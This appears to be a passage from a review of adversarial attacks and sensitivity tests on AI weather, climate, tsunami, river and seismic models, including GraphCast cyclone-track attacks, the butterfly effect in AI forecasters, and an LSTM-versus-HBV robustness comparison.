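Where WAAPO changed the temperature, the change was two to three times as large as the random noise. A forecaster would notice an initial condition that was wrong by 12 °C across South America, and a physics-based model would also give a very different forecast from it. Without a random-noise control limited to the same variable and region, WAAPO provides little evidence that FourCastNet is unusually sensitive.

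### Moving a cyclone in GraphCast

Cyclone path forecasts are a natural target because authorities use them to decide whom to evacuate. In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) tried to change the predicted paths of ten major cyclones in GraphCast's forecasts. A separate program, TempestExtremes, finds the storms in each forecast by looking for low-pressure areas with a warm core. It follows fixed rules and has no usable gradient, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate it.

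Cyc-Attack first finds an altered forecast that would give the desired track. It then searches for starting states from which GraphCast would produce a similar forecast. This is difficult because the attack can alter only two states, and GraphCast then runs for 38 steps, or nine and a half days. A target track counted as reached if the forecast track came within two degrees, or about 220 kilometres, of at least half of its points. Cyc-Attack reached 65% of its targets, compared with 4% for a simpler gradient attack.

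For Hurricane Zeta, the attack could always erase the original track, but it could produce a new one only nearby. It succeeded with targets on average 180 and 240 kilometres from the original track, and failed at 480 and 755 kilometres. A realistic model might behave similarly, since a change in the surrounding winds can more easily shift a real storm a little than send it somewhere completely different.

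Each value could change by up to three standard deviations, which is not small, and some of the altered states were physically implausible. Meteorologists describe the upper atmosphere partly by the height at which the pressure falls to a given level. The greatest altered height for 500 hectopascals was about 430 metres above the maximum in the data for 285 cyclones, and for 300 hectopascals it was about 770 metres above. A simple range check would have caught these heights, though the researchers call the excess slight.

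Their own detector was less effective. It learned the usual patterns in each variable and measured how badly a new state fitted them, averaged over the map. At a threshold that would flag 5% of normal states, it caught three of the ten attacks. With more weight on the variables that Cyc-Attack disturbs most, it caught eight. At the strictest threshold, which would flag 1% of normal states, neither version caught any. The improved detector had learned from examples of the same attack, so it might do worse against a different one.

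Froelich and Engelke (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, attacked a version of GraphCast with a finer, quarter-degree grid. They could also control the tracks, but the storms looked unrealistic because the attacked forecasts smoothed the steep changes in temperature, wind and pressure height near a cyclone's centre even more than GraphCast normally does. The problem persisted in a version of GraphCast that other researchers had retrained to preserve fine detail. A forecaster who examined the whole storm might therefore become suspicious, but the track alone would give no warning.

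### Forecasts made directly from observations

Newer AI systems forecast directly from instrument readings, without a separate assimilation step. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) cites several, including GraphDOP and AIFS-DOP. An attacker targeting these systems would not have to work out how altered readings change a gridded input. Imgrund and colleagues point out that one could compute the gradient of the forecast with respect to each reading.

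There appears to be no published attack on the readings fed to such a system, though researchers have begun to study how these systems use their inputs, for example in *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025). Removing the assimilation step could make forecasts more or less vulnerable to false readings. A physics-based background makes it harder for false readings to pull the initial condition far from a plausible state, and a network trained only on past readings may lack that protection. But such a network could learn to give little weight to a reading that disagrees with its neighbours.

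Researchers could test this now on Aardvark, an end-to-end system with public weights and a public dataset. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) used these to build an ensemble version. The version of Aardvark trained as a single unit is available for only one forecast length, but the separately trained parts cover the others. Researchers could alter one satellite's readings, keep every change within the instrument's normal error, and compare the resulting forecast with one made from random errors of the same size.

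## Do weather and climate models respond to small changes as the real system does?

Nobody can rerun the real atmosphere from a slightly different starting state, so researchers compare AI weather models with physics-based ones. Several AI models respond much as physics-based models do when the initial errors are as large as those in ordinary forecasts, but they respond wrongly to very small errors. A model can also forecast accurately even when its sensitivities to individual inputs are badly wrong.

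### The butterfly effect

The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the initial condition grow. In today's forecasts they double in about a day. If errors always grew at that rate, better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. Each thousandfold reduction in the initial error would add about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used a simplified model of turbulence to show why reducing the initial error might not extend weather forecasts indefinitely. Errors in the smallest motions grow fastest and spread to larger ones, so even the largest weather patterns become unpredictable after about two weeks, however small the initial error. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) uses "butterfly effect" for this hard limit rather than for chaos in general.

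Tiny errors in a weather forecast grow in three stages. They first grow rapidly in storm clouds, where condensing moisture releases heat, and within 6 to 12 hours the pattern of clouds is completely different from what it would have been without them. The errors then spread outwards through waves and through air flowing out of the cloud tops. Finally, they grow into errors in the position and strength of whole weather systems. The initial errors in ordinary forecasts are large enough to go straight to the final stage. The first two stages would dominate only if those initial errors were reduced to below about 10% of their present size.

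### Worst cases in physics-based models

Meteorologists were computing worst-case perturbations in the 1990s, long before anyone attacked a deep image classifier. They started with singular vectors. Over a short forecast, a small perturbation d of the initial condition changes the forecast by about Jd, where J is the forecast's Jacobian. The first singular vector is the direction in which perturbations grow the most, as measured by ‖Jd‖/‖d‖. The second is the direction of greatest growth among those perpendicular to the first, and so on.

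J is far too large to write down, so meteorologists use a tangent-linear model, which computes Jd for any d, and an adjoint, which multiplies by the transpose Jᵀ. Repeatedly running one and then the other turns almost any starting perturbation towards the first singular vector. ECMWF adds singular vectors to the initial conditions of its ensemble forecasts so that the ensemble includes some of the most damaging errors. Adjoints can also help to estimate a model's parameters, as Errico explains in *What Is an Adjoint Model?* (1997).

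Singular vectors assume that doubling a perturbation doubles its effect, which fails for large perturbations and long forecasts. Mu Mu and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2003, the conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation (CNOP). It is the d that solves

maximize ‖M(x + d) − M(x)‖ subject to ‖d‖ ≤ δ

where M is the full forecast model, x the initial condition and δ the perturbation budget. This is the same problem as an attack that maximizes prediction change, and one common way to solve it closely resembles PGD.

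Meteorologists use a CNOP to find a real instability of the atmosphere, for example to decide where extra observations would help most. They assume that the model is right, and they often set δ to the normal error in the initial condition. An adversarial test is instead meant to find a fault in the model. A CNOP computed for an AI model could reveal either a real instability or a fault, and researchers can tell which only by running a trusted model.

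### Tiny changes in six AI models

Selz and Craig tested whether AI models reproduce the butterfly effect. They began with ECMWF's estimate of the weather on 26 June 2021, a day with strong storms over North America. They took five samples of the usual uncertainty in that estimate, shrank them to 0.1% of their size, and ran each model from the five resulting states. They compared the AI models mainly with ICON, a physics-based model, on a 2.5-kilometre grid that can simulate large storm clouds directly.

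In ICON, the variance between the five forecasts of the wind about 9 kilometres up grew by about five orders of magnitude in 12 hours. Variance is a squared quantity, so the wind differences grew about 300-fold, from 0.1% of the usual uncertainty to roughly a third of it. None of the AI models reproduced this growth in a physically consistent way.

Selz and Craig then varied the initial perturbations from 100% down to 0.1% of the usual uncertainty, to see whether each model implied a limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast. They ran ICON on coarser grids for these tests, and ran three of the AI models on ordinary processors (CPUs) as well as the graphics processors (GPUs) that AI models normally use.

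| Model and processor | Fast early growth | Implied forecast limit |
|---|---|---|
| ICON (CPU) | Yes, mainly where it rains | 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather, Aurora (GPU) | No | None |
| FourCastNet, NeuralGCM (CPU) | No | None |
| GraphCast (GPU) | Yes, from numerical noise | About 15 days |
| GraphCast (CPU), NeuralGCM (GPU) | Yes, from numerical noise | About 17 days |
| FourCastNet, GenCast (GPU) | Weak, from numerical noise | Unclear |

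The noise was spread fairly evenly over the map instead of following the rain. It probably came from rounding errors, which can be larger than the tiny perturbations being tested because AI models store numbers with less precision on GPUs. On CPUs, the noise disappeared from FourCastNet and NeuralGCM and shrank in GraphCast. The fast growth in these models was therefore a computing artefact, although it made them look more realistic.

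AI models produce smoother weather maps than ICON, but this doesn't seem to explain why they miss the fast early growth. ICON still showed that growth on an 80-kilometre grid, where its maps were about as smooth as those of most of the AI models.

Selz and Craig think the training data are responsible. The models learned from estimates of past weather whose errors are about 1,000 times as large as the perturbations in this test. Most were also trained to minimize an average error, which favors forecasts close to the mean of the possible outcomes of an uncertain starting state. Two starting states that differ by far less than that uncertainty should then lead to nearly the same forecast. This would also explain why NeuralGCM fails, a hybrid that computes large air movements from physical equations and uses a network for the rest.

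This is a sensitivity mismatch in which the models respond too little to small changes. A test that measured only how much predictions change would therefore rate Pangu-Weather above ICON, even though ICON is more realistic.

The mismatch probably does little harm to everyday forecasts. After about two days, errors grew at similar rates in all the models. Selz and Craig's pilot study, *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), also found that Pangu-Weather broadly matched physics-based simulations when the initial errors were the usual size. The newer results come from a single starting date, but they cover the whole globe and so include both summer and winter.

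### Too stable and too unstable at once

In Selz and Craig's test, GenCast amplified tiny perturbations only weakly, but the attack described in the previous section made it forecast near-hurricane winds with changes that nominally amounted to 0.25% of the usual error. These results can both be true because an attacker can concentrate a perturbation entirely in the most sensitive direction, while a random perturbation is spread over all directions.

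For example, suppose a model has a million inputs. Perturbations in one direction grow 100-fold, while those in every perpendicular direction shrink to a tenth. On average, a random perturbation has only a millionth of its squared size in the growing direction, so its typical growth factor is

√((100² + 999,999 × 0.1²) / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.14

Random perturbations therefore shrink to about 14% of their size, while the worst one grows 100-fold. If the real system tripled every perturbation, the model would respond far too weakly to random perturbations and 33 times too strongly to the worst one.

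Winkler and Denhard (2025), in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, computed Pangu-Weather's fastest-growing perturbations, called singular vectors, every day for three months. Their method, which needs no adjoint, runs the model from a noisy initial condition, uses the resulting change in the forecast as the next perturbation, and repeats. Random noise shrank substantially in the first 24-hour step and took about four days to regain its original size, whereas the singular vectors grew from the start.

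This alone doesn't show a fault in the model. Random noise may not grow at first in physics-based models either, because it has to form larger patterns before it affects whole weather systems. The singular vectors of Pangu-Weather also look physically sensible. They concentrate on temperatures near the ground and winds in the jet streams, and when Winkler and Denhard started from random noise, similar patterns had emerged after two days. But Winkler and Denhard didn't compute singular vectors for a physics-based model on the same days, so the growth could be too fast or too slow. They also searched only 96 dimensions in a space of about 13 million, so they may have missed faster-growing directions.

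Several differences make it hard to compare the GenCast attack directly with Selz and Craig's test:

- **Size.** The attack's 0.25% could mean added noise of either 0.25% or 7% of the normal error, as the previous section explained. That is 2.5 or 70 times the size of the perturbations in Selz and Craig's test.
- **Inputs.** The attack altered both of GenCast's starting states, while Selz and Craig altered only the later one.
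- **Model version.** The attack used a one-degree grid. Selz and Craig used a quarter-degree version with extra training on ECMWF's operational data.
- **Outcome.** The attack aimed for extreme weather at one place. Selz and Craig measured high-altitude winds averaged over the globe.

A fair comparison would use one version of GenCast, apply chosen and random perturbations of the same size, and run ICON from the same states.

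### Accurate forecasts with wrong sensitivities

In a simpler system, researchers can compare a surrogate's sensitivities with the correct ones. Chen, Zhan and colleagues made this comparison in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (2026), for convection in a thin layer of fluid heated from below and cooled from above. They trained four surrogates on the same 50 simulations with the same loss function. Two, FNO and AFNO, are Fourier-type neural operators. The other two, Swin Transformer and IFactFormer, use attention, which lets a network weigh information from different parts of the field.

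All four surrogates forecast well, with an average relative error that stayed below about 0.12 over 100 steps, and below 0.06 for IFactFormer. Chen and colleagues then examined how the average temperature in a small target region, 20 steps ahead, depended on the temperature and velocity everywhere at earlier times. They computed these sensitivities for each surrogate from its gradient, and the correct values from the adjoint of the solver that had produced the training data.

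They compared the two sets of sensitivities in two ways. Cosine similarity compares only the patterns, and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For a surrogate's sensitivities g and the adjoint's sensitivities h, it is

g · h / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

The relative error, ‖g − h‖ / ‖h‖, also takes strength into account.

| Surrogate | Rank by forecast accuracy | Cosine similarity | Relative error of sensitivities |
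|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | 0.3 | about 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | 0.3 | about 2 |

Three of the four surrogates did worse than one that didn't respond to its inputs at all, which would have a relative error of exactly 1. In the correct pattern, the target's temperature depended on a continuous band of fluid upstream, which the flow would later carry into the region. Swin Transformer broke this band into patches of opposite sign and exaggerated the sensitivity near the target, even though it was the second-best forecaster.

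The relative error also gives a rough measure of adversarial vulnerability. For a small Euclidean budget ε, the largest error that an attack can add to the predicted temperature is ε‖g − h‖, and the largest change it can cause in the true temperature is ε‖h‖. The ratio of the two is the relative error. The worst perturbation for FNO or Swin Transformer would therefore add an error about twice as large as the biggest real change possible with that budget. For IFactFormer, the figure is 0.6. (These figures are approximate, because Chen and colleagues averaged over several times and over temperature and velocity.)

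They didn't run such an attack, but they did run a fixed set of perturbations through the solver and all four surrogates. Each surrogate responded as its own gradient predicted. The responses differed from the solver's by much more than nonlinear effects could explain, though IFactFormer's were again the closest. This is good evidence that the mismatch is real, but it comes from an idealized two-dimensional flow, and the four networks differ in too many ways to show which design feature matters.

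Even in a system with three variables, a network can forecast accurately but respond wrongly to small changes. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network on the chaotic equations that Lorenz published in 1963. The network explained 99.99% of the variation in the test data, but its sensitivities were least faithful in the stable regions, where its forecasts were most accurate. Errors hardly grow in those regions, so a network can have many different wrong sensitivities and still forecast well.

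### Sensitivities of full weather models

Comparing sensitivities is harder for a full weather model, because nobody has an adjoint of the real atmosphere. Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024) studied the tangent-linear and adjoint versions of GraphCast and NeuralGCM in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*. In later work, summarized by Higgs and colleagues, they compared both models' sensitivities with those of MPAS-A, a conventional model.

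Wind carries weather, so a forecast for one place should depend on conditions upstream. GraphCast's sensitivities lacked the expected upstream pattern and stayed partly at the forecast location. GraphCast was also about ten times too sensitive to moisture. NeuralGCM's sensitivities contained noise from one vertical level to the next. These are serious faults for data assimilation, which would use the sensitivities to correct the initial condition. But Chen and colleagues point out that the models differ from MPAS-A in resolution and in the processes they represent, and these differences may explain some of the disagreement.

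In a more favorable comparison, Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025) studied cyclone Xynthia with a relative of FourCastNet and with the adjoint of a physics-based model. According to Higgs and colleagues, both models traced the storm's strengthening to the same narrow band of moist air, although the AI model's sensitivities were smoother. One well-known storm isn't enough to tell how often this happens, but the result shows that an AI model can learn a realistic sensitivity without training on derivatives.

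### Do the worst perturbations carry over to a physics-based model?

Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, computed conditional nonlinear optimal perturbations (CNOPs) for FuXi, an AI weather model. For 12 cyclones in the western Pacific, they searched for the perturbation to the initial condition that would most change the forecast around the storm five days later. They limited its size to about that of the normal error in the initial condition. They then added the CNOPs to the initial condition of WRF, a physics-based model, a test that the attacks in the previous section lacked.

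In both models, the CNOPs changed the forecast more than random perturbations of the same size did. They also changed it more than perturbations made from FuXi's earlier forecast errors. For Typhoon Chanthu in 2021, the CNOP moved the storm's predicted position by more than 1,400 kilometres in both FuXi and WRF. It did so partly by strengthening a neighbouring high-pressure system and weakening a trough over western China, so that the storm headed west instead of turning north.

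These results are strong evidence that AI models learn some of the atmosphere's real instabilities. With only the FuXi result, the 1,400-kilometre shift might have looked like a fault in the network.

But Pu and colleagues designed their search to find realistic perturbations. They removed patterns smaller than about 200 kilometres from the gradient and left moisture and surface conditions unchanged. In Sun's experiments with simpler flows, the most damaging attacks contained fine ripples, which this filter would have removed. Pu and colleagues also allowed much larger perturbations than the nominal 0.25% in the GenCast attack. A small, unfiltered perturbation could still exploit a fault in FuXi. Repeating the test without the filter, and again running WRF from the result, would show whether it does.

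### Improving a forecast by changing its starting state

The gradient used to attack a weather model can also improve its forecasts. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, adjusted GraphCast's starting states for 732 times in 2020 until its forecasts matched the recorded weather of the next 14 days as closely as possible. The adjustments were about as large as the normal errors in a starting state, and they cut the mean squared error at ten days by 86%, which means the typical error fell by about 63%. The method works only in hindsight, because it uses the recorded weather of the days being forecast.

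Mathematically, this is a targeted attack with the real weather as its target. Vonich and Hakim consider this possibility and argue that their adjustments are mostly not adversarial. One of their reasons is that an attack increases the loss, while their adjustments reduced it. This argument is weak because a targeted attack also reduces a loss, the distance to the attacker's target.

Their physical evidence is more persuasive. On average, the adjustments strengthened the rising air near the equator and the sinking air in the subtropics, and other studies suggest ERA5 makes this circulation too weak. But adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%. Almost all the improvement came from changes specific to each date, which are harder to interpret.

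Vonich and Hakim also gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather. The improvement was largest at four days, when the error was 21% lower on average, compared with 62% lower for GraphCast. Some Pangu-Weather forecasts became worse. Pangu-Weather was at a disadvantage because it takes only one of the two starting states and doesn't use all the adjusted variables. The gap still suggests that many of the adjustments compensate for GraphCast's faults. The rest may correct real errors in the initial condition, or errors that both models learned from ERA5.

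The slow error growth also suggests that the adjustments did more than correct the initial condition. When Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast from starting points with small random differences, the differences shrank at first and then doubled about once a day. In the adjusted forecasts, the squared error took 5.8 days to double. Any small error left in the initial condition should have grown much faster. The optimization probably adjusted the starting states so that growing errors offset one another, keeping the forecast close to the known weather.

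Selz and Craig consider the missing butterfly effect a defect of AI models, while Vonich and Hakim think the real atmosphere may be more predictable than meteorologists believe, with small-scale errors having only a weak effect on large weather systems. GraphCast's accurate long forecasts aren't enough to show which view is right, because the optimization that adjusted the initial states could exploit GraphCast's faults. Vonich and Hakim suggest running physics-based models from the same adjusted states. Their case would be far stronger if those forecasts also stayed accurate for much longer than two weeks.

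### El Niño and longer-term changes

Chen and colleagues also examined CTEFNet, a network that predicts El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific. It uses 12 months of ocean and atmosphere data to forecast sea temperatures in the central and eastern equatorial Pacific, with useful skill up to 20 months ahead. They had no adjoint to compare the network with, so they used three indirect checks.

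First, they averaged the model's sensitivities over 11 El Niño events. The main patterns remained when they left out the strongest events one at a time. Second, they altered sea temperatures and winds in the input, and the forecast changed by about as much as the gradient predicted. Third, the patterns matched known causes of El Niño. From about nine months ahead, for example, the forecast responded to warmth in the eastern Pacific and to westerly winds, which help push warm water east.

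Only the third check compares the model with the real climate. The first two show that the sensitivities are consistent and describe the model correctly, but a consistently wrong model would also pass them. Averaging over events also hides sensitivities that vary from one forecast to the next, which an attacker could exploit. The results make it more likely that CTEFNet's skill has a physical basis, but they provide little evidence about its worst-case behavior.

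A climate emulator, which is a surrogate for a climate model, has to respond correctly to lasting changes in forcing, such as more carbon dioxide or a brighter Sun. CTEFNet can't be used to test this, because its inputs don't include greenhouse gases and Chen and colleagues removed the long-term trend from its data. Training an emulator on the historical record alone makes it hard to separate the effects of carbon dioxide and ocean temperatures. The two have risen together, so many different combinations of sensitivities would fit the record equally well. A direct test would change only carbon dioxide in both the emulator and a physics-based climate model, and compare the resulting changes in long-term averages.

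## What do tests on tsunami, river and seismic models show?

Changing ground-movement readings by 0.5% altered a neural network's tsunami forecast by 36%. But a learned river model lost less skill under attack than the conventional model tested alongside it. Most published tests of seismic models use random noise, so the models' worst-case behavior is largely unknown.

### A tsunami forecast from ground movements

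When an earthquake strikes under the sea, satellite-positioning stations on land record how far the ground moves. In *A Stability Analysis of Neural Networks*, Rim, Suri and colleagues (2024) attacked a network that uses a few minutes of these readings to forecast several hours of waves. Its input is 92,160 numbers, which give the movement in three directions at 60 stations and 512 moments. Its output is the water height at three gauges, one in Discovery Bay in Washington State. Some of the same researchers had trained the network on 1,300 simulated earthquakes.

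Rim and colleagues called the network unstable if a 0.5% change in the input changed the forecast by more than 10%. Both percentages are ratios of Euclidean norms. They say a 0.5% change is well within the noise of real measurements.

### Splitting the network into a fixed and a changing part

Their analysis looks for the input directions that cause the instability. A typical network alternates between linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights, and a nonlinear step called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Rim and colleagues first write ReLU as a matrix multiplication:

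ReLU(z) = (I − vvᵀ) z

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and v is a vector of length 1 that is proportional to z where z is negative and zero elsewhere. For example, if z = (3, −4, −3), then v = (0, 0.8, 0.6). The product vvᵀz is (0, −4, −3), and subtracting it from z leaves (3, 0, 0), which is ReLU(z).

The matrix vvᵀ has rank 1, which means that it responds to only one direction of its input. A layer followed by ReLU is therefore the same as the layer's weight matrix A plus a rank-1 correction M that depends on the input. For a network with L layers, multiplying everything out gives

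f(x) = (F₀ + F_σ(x)) x

F₀ is the product of all the weight matrices, and it is the same for every input. F_σ is the sum of all the terms that contain at least one correction. A deep network has thousands of these terms, but together they respond to at most L − 1 input directions. The tsunami network has 17 convolutional layers, so F_σ responds to about 16 directions out of 92,160. (This network halves negative numbers instead of removing them, which changes the algebra only slightly.)

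A singular value decomposition then ranks these directions by how strongly F_σ amplifies them. If F₀ caused the instability, the same perturbations would be harmful for every input. Adversarial perturbations usually differ from one input to the next, so Rim and colleagues conjecture that F_σ causes the instability.

To study small changes around one input, they hold F_σ fixed at its value there. This approximation has a first-order error because v also changes with the input, although they write that it is accurate to first order. If z changes from (3, −4, −3) to (3, −3.9, −3.1), ReLU still returns (3, 0, 0). With the old v, the formula returns (3, 0.084, −0.112), an error about as large as the change in z.

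The expansion is therefore only a rough guide to the unstable directions. Computing the singular vectors of the network's Jacobian, a method meteorologists use, would give the worst very small perturbations exactly. The Jacobian has only 768 rows, one for each output, so computing all of it is feasible. Rim and colleagues test their directions on the full network but don't compare them with these singular vectors.

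### How far the forecast moved

They ran PGD on one simulated earthquake, then split the resulting perturbation into the part along the expansion's directions and the remainder. They rescaled each part to 0.5% of the input to make the comparison fair.

| Perturbation | Size | Change in forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Full PGD attack | 0.5% | 36% |
| Part in the expansion's directions | 0.5% | 34% |
| One direction from the expansion | 0.5% | 29% |
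| Remainder of the attack | 0.5% | 3% or 8% |
| Brownian noise | 5% | 24% |

The paper gives two different figures for the remainder, but both are far below 34%. So a few directions account for most of the damage, and the expansion finds them even though it is an imperfect approximation.

White noise, which is independent at every station and moment, had little effect even at a size of about 5%. It spreads evenly over all 92,160 directions, so on average only √(16/92,160), or 1.3%, of its size lies in the 16 sensitive ones. White noise of 5% has a size of only 0.07% in those directions, while the attack put most of its 0.5% there.

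Brownian noise is a greater practical concern. It drifts, because each value equals the previous one plus a random step. In 1,000 random draws, it changed the forecast by up to five or six times its own relative size, so ordinary drift of 5% could change a tsunami forecast by a quarter without any attacker. The PGD attack changed the forecast by 72 times its own relative size, so the direction of the perturbation still mattered a great deal.

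Rim and colleagues measured how much the prediction changed when they altered the readings, without computing a new true answer. That is reasonable if the alterations represent faulty readings, but it doesn't show that the network causes the instability. They point out that a tsunami is generally a stable function of the earthquake, but the forecaster has to infer the earthquake from stations on land. Movement far offshore may leave only a faint trace at those stations, and a conventional method might also fail to distinguish that trace from noise. Giving the same altered readings to a conventional method would show how much of the instability comes from the network.

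The test also covers only one network from a group of 25. If forecasters averaged all 25 and the other 24 didn't respond to the perturbation, the average would change by about 1.4%. Perturbations designed against the whole group, or drift that affects every network in the same way, could change it more.

Rim and colleagues cut the effect of Brownian noise from 24% to 3% by removing the sensitive directions from it, and they present this as a possible defence. But they filtered the noise before adding it to the signal. A real warning system receives signal and noise already mixed, and filtering the mixture could also remove information about the earthquake.

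### River models in 1,347 catchments

Unlike the tsunami study, research on river flow includes a comparison with a conventional model. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* (2026) tests two models on 1,347 German catchments, areas of land that each drain to a particular point on a river. Both models predict daily flow from precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration, the amount of water that would evaporate if the ground never dried out.

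The learned model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the days in order and carries a memory from one day to the next. The researchers trained a single LSTM for all the catchments on data from 1981 to 2010 and tested it on the following decade. The conventional model, HBV, represents each catchment as five connected stores of water, from the snowpack to deep groundwater.

The researchers used a version of HBV whose gradients can be computed, so they could attack both models directly with FGSM. The main attack raised or lowered each daily input by 0.2 millimetres of water or 0.2 °C. They then set any negative precipitation or evapotranspiration values to zero.

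They measured skill with the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE):

KGE = 1 − √((r − 1)² + (a − 1)² + (b − 1)²)

Here r is the correlation between predicted and observed flow, a is the ratio of their standard deviations, and b is the ratio of their averages. A perfect prediction scores 1.

| Median over catchments | LSTM | HBV |
|---|---|---|
| KGE before the attack | 0.833 | 0.681 |
| KGE after the attack | 0.728 | 0.517 |
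| Loss of KGE in each catchment | 0.082 | 0.156 |
| Increase in mean squared error | 0.075 | 0.133 |

HBV typically lost almost twice as much skill as the LSTM, and the attacked LSTM still had a higher median KGE than the unattacked HBV. HBV's lower starting KGE doesn't explain the difference, because among catchments where a model started with a KGE between 0.8 and 0.9, the median loss was 0.117 for HBV and 0.075 for the LSTM.

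When researchers attacked a classical method here, it lost more skill than the network did. This is evidence against the claim that learned models are especially fragile, which the 2024 version of the five-field study made without attacking a classical method.

The result may not apply to other networks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* cites earlier attacks on LSTMs that raised prediction errors by more than 25% in one case and about tenfold in another. The river LSTM also receives only three weather values a day, and a network that receives whole weather maps might be far more vulnerable, as the German wind-power model was.

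### More robust, or just less responsive?

The researchers compared every prediction with the recorded flow, so they measured old-truth error. This measure suits false weather data, and the LSTM is the more robust of the two models by it. False data are a realistic concern for water managers. Intruders once gained access to a system that uses temperature and water-level readings to regulate the outflow of a dam in New York, although they apparently only gathered information.

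If the perturbation represents different weather, the real river would respond too. Normal errors in daily precipitation are 1 to 2 millimetres, but they go in both directions and mostly cancel over time. FGSM changes precipitation by only 0.2 millimetres, but it can push in the same direction for weeks. If a model overestimates the flow for a long period, the attack can add water throughout that period. The researchers compared two precipitation records for one typical catchment and found that the daily values differed by 1.38 millimetres on average, while the long-term averages differed by only 0.09 millimetres, less than half of a lasting 0.2 millimetre shift.

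A lasting shift of this size could raise a real river's flow by half. If precipitation rose by 0.2 millimetres a day and evaporation fell by the same amount, 0.4 millimetres more water a day would eventually reach the river, and German catchments release only about 0.8 millimetres a day on average. Even an extra 0.1 millimetres a day would raise the average flow by an eighth and reduce the KGE of an otherwise perfect model from 1 to 0.875. Models that respond correctly to the shift could therefore show losses as large as those in the table.

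HBV accounts for all the water that enters a catchment, but the LSTM isn't required to. HBV's greater loss of skill might therefore be the right response to a change in the weather, and the LSTM might be responding too little. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which model's response is right, because nobody knows how a particular catchment would react. Both models were more sensitive in dry catchments. Real rivers there can also respond abruptly, because extra rain may produce no flow until the soil is wet enough.

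Researchers could help settle this by adding 0.2 millimetres of rain to every day and checking whether the LSTM's predicted average flow rises by a plausible amount, given how much of the extra water should evaporate. They could also compare the model's response with measurements from wetter and drier years.

The same experiment would test whether FGSM found the worst case. The researchers argue that it came close, because the predicted flow changed almost in proportion to the size of the perturbation and an iterative attack gave similar results in several catchments. But even for a linear model, the squared error over ten years can have several peaks across the possible perturbations, and an iterative attack that starts from the same point as FGSM may end up at the same one. FGSM exaggerates the errors a model already makes, which change sign over time. A steady shift could do more harm,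 because the extra water would build up in the ground.

The study also has only a limited random-noise control. The researchers tried 100 random patterns in one catchment, but only to check that the response was roughly linear, not to compare the loss of skill. Under the square-root law, a gap between the effects of FGSM and random noise would be normal anyway, in the real river as well as in the model.

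### Earthquake detection and fault mapping

Many neural networks in seismology are classifiers, or close to it. One example is phase picking, which means finding when an earthquake's fast P waves and slower S waves reach a station. *PhaseNet* (Zhu and Beroza, 2018) introduced a network that estimates, for each moment in a recording, the probabilities of a P arrival, an S arrival and noise. An attack could make the network miss an arrival, which is an ordinary classification error, or place it at the wrong time. Seismologists use the arrival times to locate the earthquake, and P waves travel at roughly 6 kilometres per second in the upper crust, so a timing error of 0.1 seconds corresponds to about 600 metres of travel.

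*Towards robust, reliable earthquake detection with deep neural networks*, a conference abstract, describes adversarial tests on existing earthquake detectors but gives no success rates. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) notes that most research on these detectors aims for accuracy on fairly complete networks of stations, and that much less of it examines even ordinary problems such as missing channels or increased noise.

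Fault mapping is also classification, since the network labels which points in an underground image belong to a fault. *A Large-scale Benchmark on Geological Fault Delineation Models* (2025) studies how well such models work on data that differ from their training data, not how they respond to a chosen perturbation. Estimating an earthquake's magnitude or the strength of shaking is regression, but worst-case tests of networks for these tasks are hard to find.

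### Images of the underground

Learned seismic imaging is a regression task, and researchers have tested it mainly with random noise. Full-waveform inversion searches for a map of underground wave speeds that reproduces the recorded vibrations. The conventional method repeatedly simulates the waves, compares them with the recording and adjusts the map. Some networks instead predict the map directly from the recording.

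*A Scoping Review of Physics Informed Machine Learning for Wave Propagation Modeling* (2026) describes how Gelboim and colleagues tested such a network by adding random and recorded field noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, which is about 32% of the signal's amplitude. The structural similarity between the predicted and true maps was still 0.9143, where 1 means identical.

That result is useful for ordinary surveys, but it doesn't rule out adversarial weakness. The tsunami network also performed well under white noise, yet failed under a chosen perturbation a tenth as large. *Reliability-calibrated deep residual full-waveform inversion using geometry-invariant physics encoding* (2026) tests a wider range of practical problems: noise, errors in the assumed shape of the source pulse, and different numbers of source shots. Its network corrects a conventional result instead of replacing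 it, which might limit how much a bad input can distort the output. Testing this would require an attack designed against the whole system.

Networks for the same imaging task can also differ in how they handle noise. *Improved impedance inversion by the iterated graph Laplacian* (2024) uses two networks to estimate acoustic impedance, the density of rock multiplied by the speed of sound in it. Both were trained on only 20 recordings with known impedance. One was prone to errors when the input was noisy, while the other was more stable.

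*SGD Jittering* (2024) includes a worst-case test on seismic deconvolution, a regression task. A source pulse blurs the echoes from underground layers, and deconvolution is used to recover the sharp reflections. The researchers searched for the most damaging change to the recording and compared three training methods. A network trained with random noise in its internal steps withstood the attack better than one trained in the ordinary way, and it preserved more detail than one trained on adversarial examples.

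In a separate test, they added a thin underground layer of a kind missing from the training data. A network that has learned to ignore small changes in a recording might miss such a layer. Seismic tests should therefore include real changes in the ground as well as false changes in the data, because a network can look robust by smoothing away the features geologists want to find.

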